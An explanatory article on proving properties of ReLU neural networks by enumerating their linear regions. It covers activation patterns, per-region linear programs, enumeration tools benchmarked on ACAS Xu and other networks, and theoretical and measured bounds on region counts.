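# Can enumerating linear regions support formal guarantees about neural network behaviour?

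## What is a linear region, and what would a guarantee say?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science in which researchers describe a system and its requirements mathematically, then use an algorithm to check whether the system meets them. Neural networks look like poor candidates for this because the numbers that define them come from training rather than from a programmer, and nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its numbers.

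For many networks, the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region the network computes an affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant. Affine functions are easy to reason about, so one could prove a property of the whole network by checking it on each region in turn. How useful this is depends on the number of regions and the property to be proved.

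### Layers and units

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), defines a layer by a matrix of weights W, a vector of constants b (the biases) and an activation function. The layer takes a vector x, computes W·x + b, applies the activation function and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves each positive entry unchanged and replaces every other entry with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

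Bollig gives a small network with two inputs and three ReLU units that computes the larger of its inputs exactly:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The last two terms together make x2, and the first adds any amount by which x1 exceeds x2. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network is close to the maximum on three sample inputs, returning 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These samples don't reveal that it fails at (−5, −5), where all three units output zero and the network returns its final bias, 0.07, instead of −5.

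### Why a fixed pattern makes the network affine

ReLU is the only nonlinear step in such a network, and it has two states. A unit is on when the sum coming into it is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, write each layer's part of the pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D keeps some entries and wipes out the others, which is exactly what ReLU does to that input. So a layer's output is D·(W·x + b), and a network with two hidden layers and an output layer computes

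f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Now hold D1 and D2 fixed. Only multiplication by constant matrices and addition of constant vectors remain, and multiplying out gives

f(x) = A·x + c, where A = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1 and c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

The network applies the same A and c to every input with this pattern. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves this for any number of layers.

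A linear region is the set of inputs that share a given pattern of on and off units. A first-layer unit is on when w·x + b > 0, where w is its row of weights. The inputs that turn it on form a half-space, and those that turn it off fill the other side of its flat boundary. The second layer receives D1·(W1·x + b1) instead of x. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, this is affine in x, so the on-or-off condition for each second-layer unit is also a linear inequality in the original input. The same argument applies to each later layer. A linear region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per unit, which makes it a convex polyhedron. It has flat sides, and a straight line between any two of its points stays inside.

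*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through an example with two hidden layers of three units each and no biases. The first layer's sums are x1, x2 and −x2. If the pattern is on, on, off in both layers, the first layer requires x1 > 0 and x2 > 0 and passes on (x1, x2, 0). The second layer's sums are then x2 − x1, x2 and 0, so its pattern adds the requirement x2 > x1. The region is the wedge 0 < x1 < x2, where the network's output is (x2 − x1) − x2 = −x1. Six units allow 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this network, because the inequalities for each of the other 57 contradict one another.

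Two neighbouring regions meet along a flat boundary face, a facet, where the sum coming into some unit is exactly zero. At that point "on" and "off" both give zero, so the two formulas agree and the function has a crease there but no jump. (The literature holds six competing definitions of a linear region, by Stargalla and colleagues' count. The one by activation pattern suits proofs best, and "region" has that meaning from here on.)

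### A network with four regions

A network small enough to work out by hand makes all this concrete:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), on the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1

The network has one hidden layer with two units. The first unit switches along the line x1 + x2 = 0 and the second along x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles.

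| First unit, x1 + x2 | Second unit, x1 − x2 | Where in the square | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right triangle | 2·x1 |
| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 |
| off | off | left triangle | 0 |

In the right triangle both units are on, so the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The matrix recipe gives the same result. The weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer adds the two units. With both units on, D changes nothing, so A is the sum of the rows, (2, 0). In the bottom triangle the first unit is off, so D sets the first row to zero and A is (1, −1), which gives x1 − x2. On the facet between the right and top triangles x1 equals x2, so their formulas, 2·x1 and x1 + x2, are equal there.

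### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". For the small network, the property will be that y is at most 2.5 on the whole square. A counterexample is an input in the stated set whose output violates the property. For example, (1, 0) is a counterexample to the stronger claim that y never exceeds 1.5, because y is 2 there.

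A property holds exactly when it has no counterexample, so verification tools check whether one exists. Gokavarapu frames this as asking whether any input in the domain leads to an output that violates the specification. The field's annual contest follows the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

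Choosing a property worth stating is harder. Nobody can write down in mathematics which pictures show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other requirements can be written as formulas. Robustness requires that small changes to a given picture leave its label unchanged. Fairness can require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. Fairness compares two inputs, but it can still be put in the form above by treating two copies of the network, side by side, as one network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a robustness property over all pairs of nearby inputs, which doubled the number of ReLU units.

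Testing sample points, the obvious alternative to proof, can miss counterexamples. The claim that y is at most 1.99 on the square is false, but almost all the inputs that violate it lie in a thin strip along the right-hand edge, and together the violating inputs cover about a quarter of one percent of the square. A hundred random test points will all miss them nearly four times out of five. This example has only two inputs, while an image classifier may have many thousands. A targeted search for counterexamples helps, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. A proof is derived from the formulas, so it also covers the infinitely many points between the samples.

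A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always outputs "unknown" is sound. A more useful example is a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately. On the square, neither unit can exceed 2, so y cannot exceed 4. This proves that y is at most 5, but leaves undecided whether y is at most 2.5. To find a tighter bound, the verifier would have to take into account that the two units reach 2 at different corners of the square and never together. A verifier that sometimes fails to reach a decision is tolerable, but an unsound one is arguably worse than none, because people stop checking a property once they believe it has been proved.

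### The network as a switched system

In control theory, a switched affine system is a finite set of modes, each with its own affine rule, plus a signal that selects the mode at each moment (*Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing*, 2024). The signal may come from outside the system, and *Stability of Switched Affine Systems* (2022) treats it as an unknown disturbance. In the kind called piecewise affine, the space of states and inputs is divided into convex polyhedra, and the one containing the current state and input determines the mode.

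A ReLU network is of the second kind. The region is the mode, the activation pattern is the switch, and the four-row table above gives all the rules for the small network. This description is exact. Cheng and colleagues instead merge many regions of a network into a few "regimes" and fit one linear model to each. The result is easier to read, but it is a different function from the one the network computes, so a proof about it would not by itself be a proof about the network.

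"Switched" suggests change over time, but a network that runs once applies only one affine rule, that of the region containing its input. The rule can change between steps when the output helps determine the next input, as it does when a network steers a vehicle. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) notes that the rule governing the whole loop changes each time the state crosses into another linear region. This happens in the small network if y is fed back as the next x1 and x2 stays at 0.6. Starting from x1 = −0.2, the outputs are 0.4, 1 and 2, with the second unit off for the first two steps and on at the third. The next input then has x1 = 2, which is outside the square, so a bound for the square no longer applies.

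### The ACAS Xu networks

One family of real networks that appears often in this field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored a prototype replacement made of 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in all. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

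Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. This is the same kind of statement as "y is at most 2.5", with a five-dimensional box in place of the square. Ladner and colleagues' competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 tasks.

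Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that the networks have no faults. Their search found a counterexample to property 8, an input on which one network's advice disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, but the fault was in the property. The networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable because they tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

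In flight, these networks run repeatedly. The previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 runs next, so each advisory affects which network produces the following one. All ten properties concern a single evaluation, so they do not establish whether a drone that follows the advice will avoid the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work.

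## How does checking every region become a proof?

Linear inequalities define each linear region, and the network is affine on it. Finding the largest output in a region therefore means maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, which is a linear program (LP). Algorithms can solve LPs in polynomial time. Solving one for each region that overlaps the input set determines whether the property holds for the whole network.

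### One linear program per region

The activation pattern gives the LP one linear inequality on the input for each unit: the sum coming into the unit is at least zero if the unit is on, and at most zero if it is off. The LP also includes the inequalities that define the input set. It maximises the region's formula, A·x + c, which the pattern also determines.

Linear programs (LPs) do not allow strict inequalities, so they must use "at least zero" in place of "above zero". Vincent and Schwager (2022) point out in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that this does no harm, because a ReLU with an input of zero outputs zero whether it is treated as on or off.

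For the small network on the square, the property is that y never exceeds 2.5. Each of its four LPs contains the inequalities −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, plus two from the units:

| Triangle | Inequalities from the units | Maximise | Largest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | the whole right-hand edge |
| top | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
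| bottom | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| left | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

None of the four values exceeds 2.5, so the property holds. The triangles cover the square, so any input with y above 2.5 would lie in one of them, and the LP for that triangle would have returned a value above 2.5. The LPs give the exact maximum, 2, whereas bounding each ReLU separately gave only y ≤ 4. When a property is false, at least one LP also returns a counterexample. If the property had been y ≤ 1.99, the LP for the top triangle would have returned (1, 1).

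Readers can check these maxima without trusting the solver. On the top triangle, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives the bound x1 + x2 ≤ 2. On the bottom triangle, adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 gives x1 − x2 ≤ 2, and on the right triangle, doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2x1 ≤ 2. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that every LP with a maximum has a short derivation like these, in which some of the inequalities are multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together.

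Properties that compare several outputs need only a small change. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The network violates this property if "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores, which is equivalent to four linear inequalities between outputs. Substituting the region's formula for the outputs turns these into four inequalities on the input. The LP solver then checks whether any input in the region satisfies all four, and the property holds if no region contains such an input.

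The harder part is listing the regions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so it has about 2 × 10^90 possible activation patterns, too many to try one at a time. Enumeration algorithms have to find the patterns that occur without trying the rest. They either cross facets from one region to the next or push the whole input set through the layers, splitting it along the way.

### Crossing facets

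Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, RPM, starts from any input that does not lie on a boundary. Running the network on this input gives an activation pattern, which gives one inequality per unit. Most of these inequalities are redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. To test an inequality, the algorithm removes it and uses an LP to maximize its left-hand side subject to the remaining ones. If the inequality still holds at that maximum, it is redundant. This can take one LP per unit, although Vincent and Schwager found that a quick comparison with a bounding box sometimes removes as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities beforehand.

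Each remaining inequality defines a facet of the region. The right triangle starts with six inequalities, two from the units and four from the square, and keeps three: x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1. The last is an edge of the square, so the algorithm does not search beyond it. Crossing x1 − x2 = 0 switches the second unit off and leads to the top triangle, while crossing x1 + x2 = 0 switches the first unit off and leads to the bottom one. The algorithm records both patterns and repeats the procedure from each. It reaches the left triangle from the top one, then again from the bottom one, but ignores it the second time because its pattern is already recorded. The algorithm then stops, having found all four regions.

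In a deep network, crossing a facet can switch more than one unit. If a second-layer unit copies the output of one first-layer unit, the two switch on and off together, so flipping only the first-layer unit would produce a pattern that no input has. Vincent and Schwager proved that a unit keeps its state unless its own boundary coincides with the facet or its inequality has become trivial (such as 0 ≤ 0). In those cases, the algorithm computes the unit's inequality on the far side and sets its state to match.

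*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the complication by working one layer at a time. Its algorithm first lists the regions that the first layer makes. Inside each region the first layer's pattern is fixed, so the second layer's boundaries are straight, and a search confined to that region can list the pieces before moving to the next layer. To find neighbours, the algorithm flips one unit of the current layer and uses an LP to test whether any input satisfies the new inequalities. If none does, the flip did not correspond to a facet.

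The algorithm also saves work when the input set is small. Before searching, it checks which units' boundaries pass through the set, and it then flips only those units. In one example, a network with a single layer of 20 units has 91 regions on a square but only 8 in the small box of interest.

### Why the search misses nothing

A missed region could contain a counterexample, so the proof depends on the list being complete. Suppose the search has stopped but missed a region. A straight line from a point in a region it found to a point in the missing one stays inside the input set, because that set is convex. If the line passes through a corner where several facets meet, moving one of its ends slightly avoids this. The line then crosses one facet at a time, and one of those crossings must lead from a region the search found to one it did not. But the search crossed every facet of every region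 it found, so it would have found that region too, and no region can be missing.

Xu and colleagues also prove, by counting, that the search reaches every non-empty region of a single layer. If the patterns of two non-empty regions differ in K units, there is always one of those units that can be flipped to move from the first region to another non-empty region, which differs from the second in K − 1 units. Repeating this reaches the second region after K steps. The result extends to deeper networks because the search is exhaustive inside each region of the previous layer. The search must end because there are finitely many patterns and the algorithm visits none of them twice.

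Both arguments require a convex input set. If the set consists of separate pieces, each piece needs its own search. Both arguments also assume exact arithmetic, but the solvers used in practice round their numbers.

### Splitting sets layer by layer

The alternative is to run the network on the whole input set at once. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) shows how to do this exactly. An affine map turns a polyhedron into another polyhedron. The ReLU step may bend it, so the method first cuts the polyhedron along the surfaces where some unit's sum is zero. On each piece, every unit is either on or off, so the ReLU only sets some coordinates to zero. Each piece goes through the next layer separately, and the final layer's output pieces form the exact set of possible outputs. The property holds if none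 of them overlaps the forbidden outputs.

In the small network, the layer's two sums are s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2. They map the square to a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The lines s = 0 and t = 0 cut the diamond into four pieces. The piece where both sums are positive stays unchanged. Two others collapse onto the axes because one coordinate becomes zero, and the last shrinks to (0, 0). The output, which is the sum of the resulting coordinates, ranges from 0 to 2 on the first three pieces and is 0 on the fourth, matching the four LPs.

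Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven units. Its 49 units allow more than 500 trillion patterns, but the computation ended with only 1,250 polyhedra. It still took about 20 minutes on a laptop, or 12 with four cores.

Much of the cost came from the way such methods stored the pieces. When a polyhedron in many dimensions is given by its inequalities, applying an affine map to it is slow, and every layer does this. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, use star sets instead. A star set consists of all points

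c + G·α, where α lies in a polytope P

Here P is a bounded polyhedron in the space of network inputs, and c and G describe the affine map that the layers so far have applied to it. Applying a layer changes only c and G, by ordinary matrix multiplication. A cut d·x ≤ e in the current layer becomes the inequality (d·G)·α ≤ e − d·c on the inputs, which is added to those that define P. For ACAS Xu, P stays five-dimensional however wide the layers are. When a star set reaches the end of the network, P is the part of one linear region that lies inside the input set, and c and G are the constants of that region's affine formula. Set splitting and facet crossing therefore produce the same list of regions.

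Bak and colleagues' tool, nnenum, handles one unit at a time. It solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest sums the unit can receive from the current star set. If both have the same sign, the unit's state is fixed and the tool moves to the next unit. Otherwise, it splits the set in two, constraining the sum to be at least zero in one part and at most zero in the other, and saves one part for later.

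Most of the paper is about doing this with fewer LPs. The tool keeps one sample input with each star set. If the sample gives a positive sum, only the minimum needs computing. The tool also keeps a zonotope, a simple shape that contains the star set and is much quicker to bound. If the unit's sum stays on one side of zero across the whole zonotope, the unit needs no LP.

The order in which the tool processed the pieces also mattered. With a limit of ten minutes per task, it settled about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu tasks when it took all the pieces through one layer before moving to the next, and about 120 when it followed each piece through the whole network before starting another. The gain came mainly from tasks with a counterexample, because the search could stop as soon as one piece reached a forbidden output.

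In 2020, with all the improvements and 12 parallel threads, nnenum became the first tool to settle all 180 tasks (properties 1 to 4 on each of the 45 networks) in under ten minutes each on a laptop. On property 9, it checked 338,600 patterns in 88 seconds. NNV, the earlier implementation of the same idea, took 12,576 seconds to check the same number. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum checked hundreds of millions of patterns over more than an hour and a half before it found a counterexample.

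Facet crossing can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. Vincent and Schwager compared RPM on property 3 with another exact method, which works layer by layer. On two networks that violate the property, RPM found a counterexample in 0.01 seconds, while the layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. RPM was slower on two networks that satisfy the property, where both methods had to enumerate every region. It took 20 and 32 seconds, compared with 9 and 17 for the other method.

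### How fast listing has become

The largest system Vincent and Schwager listed, a network that models an aircraft taxiing by camera, has 93,298 regions, and the computation took 44 hours on a desktop computer. A search that crosses facets over the whole network is awkward to divide among processors because they all need the same record of visited activation patterns. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) divided the work by layer instead and found that running time grew in proportion to the number of regions.

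*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines this division with facet crossing. Its tool, built mainly for stability proofs, arranges the regions as a tree. The first layer cuts the input set into regions, each later layer cuts those into smaller ones, and the finished regions are the leaves of the tree. Each region has exactly one parent, and the pieces of one parent never overlap those of another. A processor can therefore list the pieces inside one parent by crossing facets, keeping its own short record of patterns, without consulting the other processors. The tool passes on each region as soon as it finds it, so some processors work on deeper layers while the search of the first continues.

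Hyperlyve also replaces the LPs used to find redundant inequalities. It solves one small LP to find the largest ball that fits inside a candidate region, and discards the candidate if the ball's radius is nearly zero. Quickhull, a standard geometric algorithm, then returns all the region's facets and corners. An affine function on a bounded region always reaches its maximum at a corner, so evaluating the formula at each corner can replace the LP for the property. Yarbrough and colleagues expect the advantage to fade as the number of inputs grows, because the computation Quickhull needs rises steeply with dimension.

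They compared the tool with RPM and with Relucent, another recent enumerator, on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour. The times below are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar-lander controller | 8 | 2 layers of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Model of a 3D shape | 3 | 3 layers of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
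| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (runway taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 in 7 layers | 280,217 | over an hour | over an hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (aircraft control) | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | 6,370,164 | over an hour | over an hour | 940.2 |

The paper's headline speed-up of more than 150 times comes from comparing Hyperlyve with Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM on the same network, but RPM was slightly faster on the lunar-lander controller. Hyperlyve needed at least 4.6 seconds even for networks with a few hundred regions, which suggests a fixed startup time, so its advantage appears only when there are more regions to enumerate. In the largest enumeration, it found nearly 6,800 regions per second. These times cover only enumeration, and checking a property on each region takes additional time.

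The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of its number of regions. TaxiNet has twice as many units as Rejoin but less than a twentieth as many regions.

### What the full list gives

We can also use the complete list of regions to find the exact set of possible outputs, by applying each region's formula to that region. For the small network, this set is the interval from 0 to 2.

Enumeration can also be used backwards, to find every input that leads to a forbidden output. This set is called the preimage, and it is simple to compute region by region. If the forbidden outputs are defined by linear inequalities, substituting A·x + c for the output gives inequalities on x, which are added to those that define the region. For example, the claim that y stays below 1.5 on the square is false. It fails in the right triangle where x1 ≥ 0.75, in the top triangle where x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, and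 in the bottom triangle where x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5. Together, these inputs fill about 14% of the square. A single counterexample would show that the claim is false, but not how much of the square it fails on.

Xu and colleagues also use the list of regions to answer other questions that are easy for an affine function. To check that an output never falls as some input rises, which a bank might require of a credit model, they look at the sign of one coefficient in each region. If the check fails, they know where. They can also find the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's decision. They search outward from the input's region and shrink the search area each time they find a smaller change.

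They tested robustness on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and 60 hidden units. When each pixel could change by at most 1% of its range, the classifier could be fooled on 11 of 50 test images. With a limit of 5%, a counterexample often lay in the same region as the original image, but for some images the search passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

Enumerating every region can be far more work than is needed to answer a yes-or-no question. ACAS Xu property 1 requires a score to stay at or below 1,500, and Bak and colleagues observe that on one of the networks the score never reaches 1. Their tool, nnenum, still had to go through every pattern. Neurify, which first computes rough bounds and refines them only where they are inconclusive, was clearly faster on that property for all 45 networks. On properties 2 to 4, which are harder, nnenum was generally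 faster on tasks that took more than about two seconds.

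## How many regions are there, and how hard is the problem?

Enumeration requires solving at least one linear program per region, so the amount of computation depends on the number of regions. For a network with one hidden layer, a formula gives this number. For deeper networks, only lower and upper bounds on the maximum number are known. These bounds are very far apart, and the counts measured on real networks are well below both.

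### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a hyperplane in the input space, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a plane if it has three. If the network has n hidden units and d inputs, its regions are the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space.

Write R(n, d) for the number of pieces and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the n − 1 others cut it into R(n − 1, d − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

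R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

With no hyperplanes there is one region. The solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. It satisfies the equation because C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), the rule behind Pascal's triangle. For the small network on the square, with two units and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

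The derivation assumes the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning none are parallel and no more than d pass through any one point. Random weights satisfy this with probability one, and any other arrangement has fewer regions.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to classify points from three random clusters and then listed their regions. With two inputs, layers of 4, 8 and 16 units had 11, 37 and 137 regions in every run, matching the formula (for 16 units, 1 + 16 + 120). With three inputs and 16 units, the formula gives 697, but the average over five networks was 696.8, so one of the five searches must have found only 696. The likely cause is rounding in the solver, which can make the search miss a very thin region.

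For a fixed number of inputs, R(n, d) grows like n^d/d!, so doubling the units multiplies the regions by about 2^d. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum includes every term and equals 2^n, so every activation pattern occurs. Even one layer can have too many regions to enumerate. Gaines and Bi trained a network with eight inputs and a single layer of 128 units to predict California house prices, and stopped the search after 8 million regions. The formula gives about 1.5 trillion, which would take about seven years to list at Hyperlyve's best speed of nearly 6,800 regions per second.

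### What depth can do

Later layers can multiply regions by folding the input space. Consider a layer with one input and two units that computes

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half, since x and 1 − x give the same output, so anything the next layer does at one value of t happens at two values of x. A second copy produces four linear pieces, a third produces eight, and L copies produce 2^L pieces from 2L units. Twenty copies have 40 units and more than a million regions on the interval, whereas a single layer of 40 units on one input has at most 41.

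Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding to prove a general lower bound. A layer that outputs the absolute values of two inputs folds the plane along both axes, which places the four quadrants on top of each other. Any pattern of regions that later layers make in one quadrant then appears in all four. With more units, a layer can fold each axis into a zigzag of several strips. If a network has d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, and n is at least d, then some choice of weights gives at least

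⌊n/d⌋^(d·(L − 1)) · R(n, d)

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. The first factor counts the copies that the folds make, and the second counts the regions that the last layer draws in each copy. Such weights are not isolated freaks. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights leaves at least as many regions, so random weights have some chance of reaching this number, though it may be tiny.

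Upper bounds start from 2^N for a network with N units in total, because there are no more regions than patterns. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened this by tracking how much information about the input survives each layer. Suppose that two inputs feed a layer of two units, followed by another layer of two units. The first layer makes at most four regions:

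- Where both of its units are on, the second layer receives two independent numbers and can cut the region into four.
- Where one unit is on, the second layer receives a single number. Its two boundaries are then parallel, so they cut the region into at most three strips. There are two such regions.
- Where both are off, the second layer receives a constant and cannot cut the region at all.

The total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, compared with 2^4 = 16 patterns. For L layers with n1, …, nL units, the general bound is the sum of the products

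C(n1, j1) · C(n2, j2) · … · C(nL, jL)

over all whole numbers j1, …, jL in which each j is at least zero and at most the smallest of three quantities: d, the number of units in its own layer, and n − j for any earlier layer. The bound holds for all weights and is exact for one layer. For a fixed number of inputs and L layers of n units, it grows like n^(L·d).

Narrow layers near the input reduce the bound most, because later layers cannot restore the dimensions they remove. If the first layer has a single unit, all later boundaries are parallel. Depth does not always produce more regions. When there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer of N units can realise all 2^N activation patterns, and Serra and colleagues proved that arranging the same units in several layers of equal width always gives fewer.

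### What networks have in practice

Trained networks have far fewer regions than these maxima. Gaines and Bi also listed the regions of networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, for different numbers of inputs. The table compares their average region counts with the folding bound, which some choice of weights is certain to reach, and with the formula for the same 64 units in a single layer.

| Inputs | Regions found, on average | Folding bound | 64 units in one layer |
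|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 35.9 million | 2,081 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 1.4 billion | 43,745 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 42 billion | 679,121 |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 99 billion | 8.3 million |

The measured numbers are close to those for a single layer, so depth made little difference. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) had given a theoretical reason to expect this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proving that when the weights are random, as before training, the average number of patterns is at most about N^d, whatever the depth. In their experiments the number stayed at this level during training, even on memorisation tasks that should have pushed it as high as possible.

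For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units and five inputs, N^d is 2.4 trillion, which is tiny compared with the 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns. This helps to explain why enumeration works there at all. But the theorem concerns an average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about a particular trained network. It is also not useful for images, because with 784 inputs and 60 units, N^d is far larger than 2^N, the number of conceivable patterns.

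All these formulas depend only on a network's architecture. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimated the number of regions for individual trained networks. Their method imposes random parity conditions on the activation pattern, for example that an even number of units in a random group are on. Each condition removes about half of the patterns. If at least one pattern usually remains after r conditions, the network probably has at least 2^r regions. They also tightened the upper bound by using the trained weights to find units that never switch over the input set, since these units don't divide it.

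### How many neighbours a region has

The facet-crossing search also depends on how many facets each region has. A region could have as many facets as the network has units, but Gaines and Bi proved that, for all weights except a set of probability zero, the average is at most 2d, however wide or deep the network is.

For one layer, this is easy to check. Each of the n hyperplanes consists of R(n − 1, d − 1) facets, and each facet borders two regions, so the average is

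2 · n · R(n − 1, d − 1) / R(n, d)

For a single layer of 16 units with two inputs, the average number of facets per region is 2 × 16 × 16 / 137, or 3.74, which matches the measured value. As the number of units n grows, this average approaches 2d, where d is the number of inputs. For deep networks, the proof removes units one at a time, starting from the last layer, and counts the facets and regions that disappear.

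In an ACAS Xu network, a region has at most about ten facets on average, so nearly all of the 300 inequalities that define it are redundant.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, had earlier observed that regions have few facets both before and after training. They also built exceptions. In one, all the first layer's hyperplanes meet at a point and form a many-sided cone, which the second layer cuts repeatedly, so most regions have nearly all the cone's sides. Such an arrangement isn't in general position, so the 2d limit does not apply. The limit also concerns only the average number of facets, and individual regions can have more. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more than 2d facets, and most robustness checks begin in these regions.

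### Six definitions of a region

Published counts can differ for the same network because authors mean different things by "region". The six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues collected give four different counts for the network described earlier, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. The network outputs 0 in the upper-left quadrant, −x1 in the wedge 0 < x1 < x2, and −x2 everywhere else.

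| What counts as one region | Number |
|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| The same, leaving out sets with no area | 5 |
| A convex piece, using as few as possible that fit together face to face | 4 |
| A largest connected open set with one affine formula | 3 |
| A largest connected closed set with one affine formula | 3 |
| All inputs with the same affine formula, connected or not | 3 |

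The two extra patterns in the first row belong to the left and right halves of the line x2 = 0, where the second and third units of the first layer are both off. Below that line, the first unit switches at x1 = 0 without affecting the output, so two patterns share one formula. Merging them leaves four pieces. The formula −x2 applies both below the line and in the wedge 0 < x2 < x1. These two pieces touch, but their union is not convex. Definitions that do not require convexity merge them, which leaves three pieces. The last three definitions also disagree in another of Stargalla and colleagues' examples, with counts of 9, 8 and 7.

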